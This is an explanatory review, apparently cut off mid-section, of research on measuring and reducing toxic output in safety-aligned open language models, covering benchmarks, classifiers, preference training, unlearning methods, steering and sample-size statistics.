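# Can safety-aligned open language models be detoxified further, and when has a harmful behaviour been removed?

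## What toxicity, safety alignment and unlearning mean

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. Some of what such models write is toxic, meaning abusive, hateful, threatening or obscene. Detoxification is any intervention meant to make a model produce less toxic text. Much of the research uses open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further to make it more or less toxic.

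Human readers judge only a small part of the output in this research. A classifier scores the rest, and a text counts as toxic if its score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. A result such as "3% toxic" therefore depends on the prompts, the sampling method and the classifier as well as the model.

### From web text to an aligned model

Training begins with pretraining. The developer adjusts the model's weights on a very large body of text, most of it from the web, so that the model gives each actual next token a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no safety training. If the text so far reads like the start of an insult, a base model will often complete the insult because that is a likely continuation.

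This can happen even when little of the training text is abusive. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, scored the web pages on which OpenAI had trained its early model GPT-2 and found 4.3% of the documents toxic, compared with 2.1% in an open replica of that corpus. GPT-2 and the four other models they sampled could all produce toxic text within 100 unprompted outputs. Further training on non-toxic web pages cut GPT-2's chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted outputs from 33% to 9%, while further training on toxic pages raised it to 93%. The non-toxic pages helped less when the prompt itself was toxic, reducing the chance only from 88% to 59%, which led Gehman and colleagues to ask whether a model can ever fully forget toxic pretraining data.

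An aligned model is a released model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful output, usually in two steps. The first, instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), trains the base model on prompts paired with good answers. The second, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The older method of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to these comparisons. It then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far the language model moves from its starting point.

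Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, and in that solution the reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the reward of one answer from that of the other and the prompt term cancels. What remains contains only the language model's own probabilities, so the comparisons can train it directly. The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is

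$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ a frozen copy of it from before this stage, $y_w$ the winning and $y_l$ the losing answer, $\sigma$ the logistic function (which maps any number to one between 0 and 1), and $\beta$ a setting for how closely the model must stay to $\pi_0$. If the losing answer is abusive, training makes it less likely relative to the winning one. The loss concerns the relative probability of answers and sets no condition on what the weights still encode.

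### Prompts and scorers

The most common test material is the RealToxicityPrompts collection. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic by the classifier's score and 77,000 are not. Because toxic sentences are rare online, the collection holds far more of them than a random sample of the web would.

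The collection's "challenging" subset contains the 1,225 prompts that drew at least one output with a toxicity score of 0.9 from each of the five unmodified models Gehman and colleagues tested, the newest of which was GPT-3. Many of these prompts are themselves toxic, while others look innocent but end on an opening quotation mark or halfway through a stock phrase. Recent work relies on this subset. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) used 1,199 of its prompts and left out the rest of the collection because toxicity there was already low. A toxicity rate on the challenging subset is best read as a stress-test result, and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet toxic text.

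ToxiGen focuses on toxicity without slurs or swearwords, which web prompts mostly miss. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built the dataset by having GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign. Of these statements, 98.2% contain no slur or swearword. For part of the set, they used a toxicity classifier during generation to steer GPT-3 towards sentences the classifier would get wrong. Human annotators labelled 94.5% of a sample of the toxic statements as hate speech. The dataset is mainly for training and testing classifiers, but evaluators also use its statements to prompt language models.

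Most of this work scores toxicity with Perspective API, an online service from Google. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Its makers calibrated the score, so 0.7 should mean a 70% chance that the comment is toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that three of its authors checked texts by hand and agreed with Perspective API on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% in support of the 0.5 threshold, but the 80% is the relevant figure for model output. That figure comes from a small sample of one old model's writing.

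Perspective relies heavily on individual words, so it overrates the toxicity of harmless text that names a minority or uses African American English. Hartvigsen and colleagues show that it also fails to flag demeaning sentences that are politely worded. Google updates the service, so scores from different years are not comparable, and Saglam and Kalogerias reran every competing method for this reason. The usual alternative is Detoxify, a classifier which the company Unitary published and which researchers can run on their own machines without the version changing. Saglam and Kalogerias also used Detoxify because their method consults Perspective while it runs, so Perspective's scores alone would not be an independent test.

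### Three ways of counting

Take $n$ prompts and draw $k$ outputs for each. Let $y_{ij}$ be the $j$-th output for prompt $i$, $h(y_{ij})$ its toxicity score and $\tau$ the threshold. The plainest measure is the toxicity rate per output, the share of all outputs that reach the threshold:

$$R_{\text{output}} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[h(y_{ij}) \geq \tau\right]$$

The toxicity rate per prompt is the share of prompts for which at least one of the $k$ outputs reaches it:

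$$R_{\text{prompt}}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{j} h(y_{ij}) \geq \tau\right]$$

Expected maximum toxicity drops the threshold and averages the worst score for each prompt:

$$\text{EMT}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j} h(y_{ij})$$

Papers use "toxicity rate" or "toxicity probability" for either of the two rates, though the difference between them is large. Suppose every output has a 2% chance of being toxic, independently of the others. The rate per prompt is then $1 - 0.98^k$ for $k$ samples, or about 6% with three and 40% with 25. Expected maximum toxicity also rises with $k$. For unprompted GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues report 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. They used 25 samples per prompt in their main tests, as did *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022). Saglam and Kalogerias drew three, at a low temperature (a setting that makes the model choose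 its most likely tokens more often), so their figures measure something different from the older ones, even where the column headings match.

These measures don't assess the quality of the text, so a model that printed only blank lines would score as perfectly non-toxic. Careful papers therefore also report perplexity, which is roughly how poorly another, usually larger, language model predicts the output. Lower values indicate more fluent text. In Saglam and Kalogerias's tests of GPT-2 Large on the challenging subset, the steering method DeStein cut the rate per prompt from 64% to 6%, but perplexity rose from 4.1 to 8.7.

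### Rude text and harmful help

In the literature, "detoxification" can mean stopping a model from writing abusive language or stopping it from complying with harmful requests. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University of prompts and answers with safety labels, serves mainly the second aim, although some of its prompts invite insults. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) takes its harmful examples from this dataset. They include a request for insults about a person's smelly hair and a question about how likely it is that anyone will find a body in a public dumpster.

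A courteous, well-informed answer to the dumpster question would be harmful, but it would probably score close to zero on Perspective because it isn't rude. A short story in which a character swears at his brother scores high but doesn't help anyone commit a crime. A model can therefore improve a great deal on one aim without improving on the other, and a result on PKU-SafeRLHF is weak evidence about abusive language. From here on, "toxicity" means abusive language, not compliance with harmful requests.

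### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified data, knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. The strict definition comes from privacy law and its right to be forgotten. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who has trained a model on a dataset $D$ and now wants it to forget one part, the forget set $D_F$. The remainder is the retain set $D_R$. Unlearning succeeds if the model then behaves like one trained on $D_R$ alone, which is called the reference model. (Papers on DPO and its relatives use the same name for the frozen starting copy $\pi_0$.) Retraining from scratch on $D_R$ would meet this definition exactly, but for a large model it usually costs too much.

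Toxicity fits this definition badly, because nobody has a complete list of the toxic passages in a web-scale corpus and the harm does not come from any particular passage. Yao and colleagues therefore let the forget set be a sample of the kind of content the model should unlearn, whether or not those examples were in its training data. They also set a lower bar, since the unlearned model's answers should differ as much as possible from the harmful ones but can be nonsense or blank. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) set a higher bar in their review of the field, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They say the method should erase both the target's influence and the associated capability, and leave performance elsewhere intact. They observe that erasing the influence of data matters most for intellectual property, while erasing capabilities is the more practical goal for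 safety.

Lu and colleagues use "unlearning" even more broadly, for a method that has no forget set and instead trains GPT-2 Large by rewarding outputs that Perspective scored as non-toxic. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the share that produced at least one toxic output in 25 samples fell from 52% to 3.5%. Whether this reduction counts as unlearning depends on which of these definitions one uses.

Three training objectives recur in the literature. Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text, so this method runs the step backwards on the forget set, and a retain term continues normal training on everything else:

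$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Training minimises this quantity, and $\lambda$ weights the retain term. The forget term has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still changes the weights as strongly as before. In their experiments with gradient ascent alone, the model soon wrote gibberish about everything, which they call catastrophic collapse. Yao and colleagues found a related problem with OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta. After about 200 batches, its loss on the harmful examples had passed 60, which is very high, but it still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, its answers to harmful prompts were blank, and its replies to harmless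 questions had become worse too.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a floor under the forget term. Zhang and colleagues took the DPO loss, treated each forget example as a losing answer, and deleted the winning one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Once the model gives an example far less probability than $\pi_0$ did, the ratio and the loss are both near zero, and the example has almost no further effect on the model's weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent. In practice researchers usually add the same retain term. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors' biographies, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, where earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. TOFU tests the forgetting of facts,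 though, and unlearning a habit of speech may well work differently.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network. It goes back to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), whose concern was knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the model's activations (its internal numbers while it processes a text) at one chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ those of the frozen original. In the form that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives, with the two parts added together, the loss is

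$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\right\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector chosen before training, $c$ sets how far to push the activations and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. Training moves the activations on forget text to a meaningless point and keeps those on retain text where they were. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so that it answers wrongly or writes nonsense. Nonsense tends to get a low toxicity score, which is a reason to check the perplexity column too.

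Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. This method freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. For a square matrix, those sizes mean training about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

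These tools serve two separate purposes. One is to measure how much toxicity remains in aligned open models, and the result depends on the prompts, the number of samples and the scorer. The other is to set criteria for when toxicity has been removed. A toxicity rate near zero does not show whether the model has lost whatever produced the abuse or training has merely suppressed it.

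## The view that aligned open models have little toxicity left to remove

One view is that developers have already made abusive text so rare in aligned open models, at least in response to ordinary prompts, that a further detoxification method has almost nothing to remove. The evidence comes from developers' own figures, independent tests and the way researchers design their experiments. It supports the claim that any improvement would be too small to measure much more strongly than the claim that the toxicity is gone.

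### Developers' figures

The lowest published rates come from *Llama 2* (2023), in which Meta gave its models prompts from ToxiGen and counted the toxic outputs. The pretrained model with 70 billion parameters (weights) produced toxic text 24.60% of the time. Its aligned version, Llama 2-Chat, had a rate of 0.01%, and the three smaller Chat models scored between 0.00% and 0.02%. Other instruction-tuned models of the period did worse, with OpenAI's ChatGPT at 0.20%, Falcon-instruct at 7.89% and MPT-instruct at 16.33%, so the test was hard enough to separate careful from careless training.

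Comparable figures for recent models are scarce. According to *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), the technical reports on Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill contain no toxicity evaluation. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps ToxiGen in its safety tests but uses it to check whether a model obeys an instruction to write toxic or stereotyped sentences about a group. A model can pass by refusing, so passing is weak evidence of how it would behave when continuing someone else's text. Developers who leave toxicity out may regard it as solved or may care more about other scores, so a missing figure isn't evidence of a low rate.

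### Independent tests

The largest recent test fits the view well, though the models it used all date from 2024. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gave 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to each of four aligned open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Each model wrote one continuation per prompt at temperature 1, and Detoxify scored the continuation without the prompt. The mean scores were around 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Mistral-Nemo's was more than twice as high as the others.

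A model with a low mean toxicity score can still produce some highly toxic outputs, but the mean limits how many. If a share $r$ of the outputs scores 0.5 or more, the mean is at least $0.5r$, so $r$ is at most twice the mean. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-3B had a mean of 0.0027, so its toxicity rate per output, $r$, was at most about 0.5%. The most toxic tenth of its outputs averaged only 0.02.

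*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compares base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On non-toxic prompts, the model's "toxicity probability", which the paper describes as an average score over several outputs, was 20.33% before alignment and 2.58% after. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found similar average toxicity in open-weight and proprietary models, which is evidence against the suspicion that developers of open models take less care to limit toxicity.

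The view is strongest when limited to ordinary prompts, because toxicity depends heavily on the prompt. Toxic prompts drew far more toxicity from both versions of Llama 3.1. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports toxic ratios above 30% for four aligned models on prompts from ToxiGen, the same dataset on which Meta measured almost no toxicity.

### Six small models before and after tuning

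*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) tested base and aligned versions of the same models on the same 2,400 prompts. One thousand were a random sample of RealToxicityPrompts, and another 1,000 were prompts from that collection with a "severe toxicity" score above 0.75. The other 400 targeted race, gender, age and religion, with 100 for each. The models ran at temperature 0, always taking the most likely token, and stopped after 50 tokens. A single hate-speech classifier scored the outputs, and anything above 0.5 counted as toxic.

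The table gives the share of toxic outputs for each model family that Hawkins and colleagues tested. Microsoft did not release base versions of its Phi models. The last column shows the results of a second round of fine-tuning on Dolly, a harmless dataset.

| Model family | Base | Aligned | Aligned, then tuned on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
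| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Instruction tuning reduced toxicity in all four families that allow the comparison. Gemma-2-2B supports the view best, with 15 toxic outputs in 2,400 (0.6%). Eleven of them followed severe prompts, and only two came from the 1,000 random ones. The Llama models kept much more of their toxicity. Llama-2-7B-chat produced toxic text on 6.3% of these prompts, although Meta had reported 0.00% for the same model on ToxiGen. Using different prompts and a different scorer can evidently produce a gap this large.

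Two features of the design probably make the rates look low. The classifier's definition of hate covers abuse aimed at a group, such as a religion or an ethnic origin, so a model could swear at length without counting as toxic. Temperature 0 also shows only a model's default continuation, so a prompt that would lead to abuse once in 50 random samples will usually produce no abuse in the test. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the research, and Google's Gemma models did best, but the models and the classifier are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

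The Dolly result is much harder to reconcile with the view. Dolly is a set of 15,000 instructions and answers from the company Databricks, covering tasks such as question answering and summarising, with no intentionally toxic content. Hawkins and colleagues trained each aligned model on it once, using low-rank adaptation on a single modest graphics processor. Gemma-2-2B's toxicity rate rose from 0.6% to 6.0%, nearly back to that of its base model. Gemma-2B's rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, well above its base model's, and from 1.5% to 14.6% on the severe prompts alone. Only Llama-2-7B-chat, which had the highest initial rate, showed no credible change.

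Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Fine-tuning may make a model forget its safety training, in which case its toxicity should move back towards that of the base model. Or the model may be picking up the style of the new data, in which case different models trained on the same data should end up with similar rates. The results after one pass partly fit both explanations. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B finished close to their base models, but Gemma-2B finished above its own. All six models started between 0.6% and 6.3% and finished between 5.8% and 8.8%, a narrower range that favours the second explanation.

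Models that other people had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face were just as hard to predict. A Gemma-2B variant for customer support reached 2.4%, about twice the rate of the aligned model it was built from, and one Phi-3 variant reached 10.0%. A version of Gemma-2-2B altered to refuse fewer requests stayed at 0.8%. None of the uploaders had published a safety evaluation.

So the low rates hold for the weights a developer releases, but not for whatever a user makes from them. Gemma-2-2B-IT, the aligned version, has little toxicity to remove as released, but adapting it to a task may make it ten times as toxic, even if nothing about the adaptation looks risky.

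### How researchers act on the premise

Researchers often choose test models as if aligned ones had too little toxicity to be useful. Saglam and Kalogerias tested their detoxification method on the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Gemma 2-2B and GPT-2 Large. They explain that these models have had no safety alignment and are therefore more likely to produce toxic language when provoked. The choice is sensible, but it is evidence of what researchers expect from aligned models, not a measurement of their toxicity.

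Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, ran into the problem directly. Their method, selective pruning, removes neurons (the individual units inside the network) that matter more for an unwanted behaviour than for everything else. They ran toxic and civil comments from a public dataset through the model and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. Each neuron $n$ then got the score

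$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_F, n)}{I(D_R, n) + \epsilon}$$

where $I(D, n)$ is the neuron's importance on dataset $D$, for instance its average absolute activation, $D_F$ holds the toxic comments, $D_R$ the civil ones, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method switches off the neurons with the highest scores.

Pochinkov and Schoots measured the effect of pruning by generating 1,000 texts from a single prompt, "I don't care if this is controversial", and scoring them with Detoxify. Pruning cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity rate from 3.5% to 0.3%. But Llama-2-7B produced toxic text less than 1% of the time, so they switched to another prompt, "I swear, I just don't know if". That raised the starting rate to 1.5%, and pruning reduced it to 0.0%. Performance declined only slightly, with perplexity rising from 7.90 to 7.94 and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam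 for language models, falling from 33.6% to 33.0%.

Llama-2-7B is a base model, so even a model without safety training can produce too little toxic text for a mild prompt to be a useful test. The reduction from 15 toxic texts to none is too large to be chance. But it was measured on only one prompt, and finding no toxic texts in 1,000 does not prove that the rate is zero. A model with a true rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of producing 1,000 clean texts, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$.

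The experiment also left little room for further pruning. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned Llama-2-7B a second time, its MMLU accuracy fell to 0% and its perplexity rose above 100,000, while its toxicity rate stayed at zero.

### How many outputs a test needs

A low starting rate causes a statistical problem whichever method is under test. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a method lowers the toxicity rate per output from $p_1$ to $p_2$. The usual standard is 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. The number of outputs needed from each model is then approximately

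$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The top of the fraction measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the bottom is the square of the difference the researcher hopes to see.

For a halving from 0.6% to 0.3%, the numerator is 0.00896 and the denominator is 0.000009, which gives about 7,800 outputs per model. A halving from 60% to 30% gives about 40. Setting $p_2 = p_1/2$ simplifies the formula to $n \approx 47/p_1 - 39$, so at low rates the number of outputs is roughly inversely proportional to the starting rate. The next table applies this formula to some of the rates above.

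| Starting rate | Model and test | Source of the rate | Outputs per model to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% | Llama 2 70B, base, ToxiGen | *Llama 2* | 150 |
| 6.6% | Gemma-2-2B, base, 2,400 mixed prompts | Hawkins and colleagues | 670 |
| 4.1% | Llama-3.1-8B, aligned, same prompts | Hawkins and colleagues | 1,100 |
| 0.6% | Gemma-2-2B, aligned, same prompts | Hawkins and colleagues | 7,800 |
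| 0.01% | Llama 2-Chat 70B, ToxiGen | *Llama 2* | 470,000 |

To meet the usual standard on the 2,400 prompts that Hawkins and colleagues used, a detoxification method for aligned Gemma-2-2B would have to cut the number of toxic outputs from 15 to about three. A method that removed half of the remaining toxicity would probably look like a failure, even though that would be a good result by most standards.

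The formula assumes that the two sets of outputs are independent. Researchers can use somewhat fewer prompts if they give both models the same ones and compare the outputs pair by pair. In the most favourable case, where the detoxified model is toxic only on prompts that also drew toxic outputs from the original, about 2,600 prompts are enough to detect a fall from 0.6% to 0.3%. Sampling several outputs per prompt helps less than adding new prompts, because outputs for the same prompt tend to be alike.

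Small samples can also suggest effects that aren't there. In the 2,000-prompt pilot, Zhou added random noise to the input of Qwen2.5-3B and estimated the tail index of its toxicity scores, which measures how slowly the most extreme scores thin out. The noise appeared to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97, but each estimate used only the 100 highest scores. With 30,000 prompts, the index rose only from 0.907 to 0.916.

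The classifier sets another limit. Let $p$ be the true toxicity rate, $s$ the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches and $f$ the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = s\,p + f(1-p)$$

When $p$ is large, $f$ hardly matters. When $p$ is well below 1%, false alarms can make up most of the measured rate, and a detoxification method can remove them only by making the text so bland that the classifier no longer flags it by mistake. If $f$ were 0.3%, about half of Gemma-2-2B's 15 outputs flagged as toxic would be false alarms. A person could check all 15 in a few minutes, but finding the toxic outputs that the classifier missed would mean reading the other 2,385.

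These obstacles can be overcome for a rate like 0.6%. Zhou generated 30,000 outputs per model on a single high-end graphics processor, nearly four times as many as are needed to detect a halving of that rate. Researchers who report no room for improvement may simply have drawn too few outputs to see it.

### Rare toxicity

The same large samples show that some toxicity remains. Zhou found that 14% of the highest-scoring 1% of Mistral-Nemo's outputs scored above 0.9, which is roughly 40 outputs in 30,000. One example that scored above 0.99 is a football supporter's obscene complaint about his club, prompted by an innocuous remark about having underachieved. Meta's *Llama 2* reports near-zero toxicity but still lists toxic content among the risks that AI developers have yet to fully mitigate.

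How much such outputs matter depends on how many people use the model. On the random prompts, aligned Gemma-2-2B produced two toxic outputs in 1,000. If that rate held, a million continuations would include about 2,000 toxic ones. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two cases. RealToxicityPrompts also over-represents toxic text, so the rate for real users could be much lower, though it is probably not zero.

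Researchers can make a detoxification method's effect easier to detect by sampling more outputs, choosing harder prompts, using a base model, or first fine-tuning the aligned model to be toxic. Only sampling more outputs still tests whether the method improves the aligned model under ordinary conditions, because the other options change the prompts or the model.

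## The view that aligned open models can still be detoxified

The opposing view is that aligned open models still write plenty of toxic text when a prompt provokes it, so a detoxification method still has toxicity to reduce. Two such methods produced large reductions when researchers applied them directly to aligned models, with no toxic fine-tuning beforehand. Other researchers found high toxicity in aligned models without trying to reduce it, though mostly on prompts far more hostile than an ordinary user would type.

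### Steering with the model's own embeddings

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), which changes how a model picks each token without changing its weights. SASA assumes that the model's internal representations already separate toxic from non-toxic text well enough to act as a classifier, so it needs no second model.

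The first step is to find that separation. As a model reads, it computes an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far and from which it works out the next token. Ko and colleagues ran about two million online comments, which people had rated for toxicity, through the model and kept the embedding of each comment's last token. Let $\mu_1$ be the average embedding of the non-toxic comments, $\mu_2$ that of the toxic ones, and $\Sigma$ a matrix that describes how the embeddings spread around their averages. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and are equally common, the best boundary between them is flat. A text with embedding $z$ then lies on the non-toxic side when

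$$w^\top(z - b) > 0, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}$$

The second step happens while the model writes. For each likely next token $x$, SASA takes the embedding $z_x$ of the text with that token added and measures its distance from the boundary, $m(x) = w^\top(z_x-b)/\|w\|$, which is negative on the toxic side. It converts these distances into positive shares $\pi_m(x)$ that sum to 1, and replaces the model's original probability $\pi_0(x)$ with

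$$p(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{\beta\pi_m(x)}}{\sum_{x'}\pi_0(x')\,e^{\beta\pi_m(x')}}$$

Suppose an insult has a probability of 60% and a share of 0.01, while a neutral word has a probability of 40% and a share of 0.03. At $\beta = 100$, the neutral word's odds relative to the insult increase by a factor of $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability to 83%. A larger $\beta$ steers the model more strongly, whereas in DPO a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

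Ko and colleagues prove that this choice of $p$ maximises

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\pi_m(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where the KL divergence measures how far $p$ departs from the original probabilities. RLHF pursues the same kind of trade-off by changing the weights. SASA solves it again at every token, and the proof covers only the choice of the next token, so it does not guarantee the least toxic sentence.

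Ko and colleagues tested SASA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts. They sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and scored them with Perspective. Without SASA, expected maximum toxicity was 0.727, and 89.2% of the prompts led to at least one toxic output. At $\beta = 500$, these figures fell to 0.234 and 17.1%. Most of the improvement was already present at $\beta = 100$, where they were 0.283 and 20.8%.

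The 89.2% is a rate per prompt, so the rate per output could be far lower. If each output has an 8.5% chance of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 25 is

$$1 - (1-0.085)^{25} \approx 0.89$$

Some real prompts draw abuse almost every time and others almost never. This unevenness lowers the rate per prompt for any given average rate per output, so 8.5% is the lowest average that fits the result. The true average may be much higher.

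Ko and colleagues also ran SASA on the base model Llama-2-7B, where the rate per prompt fell from 97.4% to 44.7%, a relative drop of 54%, compared with 81% for the aligned model. They suggest that an aligned model's embeddings carry more information about toxicity, which would make the model easier to detoxify. But the aligned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is also newer and slightly larger, and a fair test would compare it with its own base version. The rate per prompt also exaggerates the gap. If every prompt is equally likely to produce a toxic output, the rate per output fell from 8.5% to about 0.75% for the aligned model and from 13.6% to 2.3% for the base model, relative drops of 91% and 83%.

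Some indirect support for the claim comes from a test in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, where models labelled ToxiGen statements as toxic or harmless. Base Llama-3.1-8B averaged 73% accuracy across the two kinds of statement, and its aligned version averaged 99.5%. The base model caught every toxic statement but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones. It may just have been bad at following the instruction, in which case its score would be weak evidence about its embeddings.

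SASA lowers toxicity only while it runs. Anyone who has the weights can sample without it and get the original 89.2%. The experiment is good evidence that an aligned model's output can still be improved, but it is not evidence that anything has been removed from the model.

### Training a model on its own corrections

Self-reflective detoxification, the method in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, changes the model's weights. It relies on the aligned model to find and repair its own toxic text in three stages.

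The model continues 8,000 ToxiGen prompts and then marks words in its own output as toxic. The most frequent ones form a signal list, usually of 50 words. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top five were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible".

In the second stage, the model generates text again, and a program checks each new word against the list. If a word matches, the model is asked whether the text is toxic. If it answers yes, it rewrites the text politely and continues from the rewrite. The last stage uses DPO to train the model on pairs of toxic originals and their rewrites, with the rewrite as the preferred response.

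The researchers used 20,000 ToxiGen prompts for training and 4,000 others for testing. They generated continuations at temperature 1, counted an output as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5, and reported the toxicity rate per output.

| Model | Toxicity rate before | Toxicity rate after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 20.0% | 1.85 | 4.44 |
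| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 21.5% | 2.77 | 3.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 8.0% | 5.38 | 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 13.7% | 2.11 | 4.82 |

Training the same models on two existing sets of toxic sentences and polite rewrites helped less. ParaDetox, which people wrote, lowered the rates only to 16–34%, and DetoxLLM, which ChatGPT wrote, only to 17–31%. The comparison favours the new method, though, because the new method's training prompts came from the same dataset as the test.

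In a second test, on prompts from ParaDetox, untreated Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a toxicity rate of 9.2%, and the version trained on its own ToxiGen corrections had 7.3%. The training therefore removed 76% of toxic outputs on prompts like those it had used, but only 20% on ParaDetox prompts. Even training on corrections to ParaDetox prompts only lowered the rate to 6.4%. The method clearly reduces toxicity in aligned models, but most of the 76% reduction seems specific to one style of prompt.

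### Sixty-two models in 17 languages

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, surveyed a much wider range of models. From over 100 million web documents, they picked 25,000 for each of 17 languages, split equally among four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each as a prompt. They found too little toxic text in nine of the languages, so they added machine translations, which make up about a sixth of the collection. The prompts average about 400 tokens and are far longer than the half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts.

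The main test used 5,000 prompts per language. For each prompt, they sampled ten outputs of up to 512 tokens at temperature 0.7 and scored them with Perspective. They used a chat template (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply) where a model's documentation required one.

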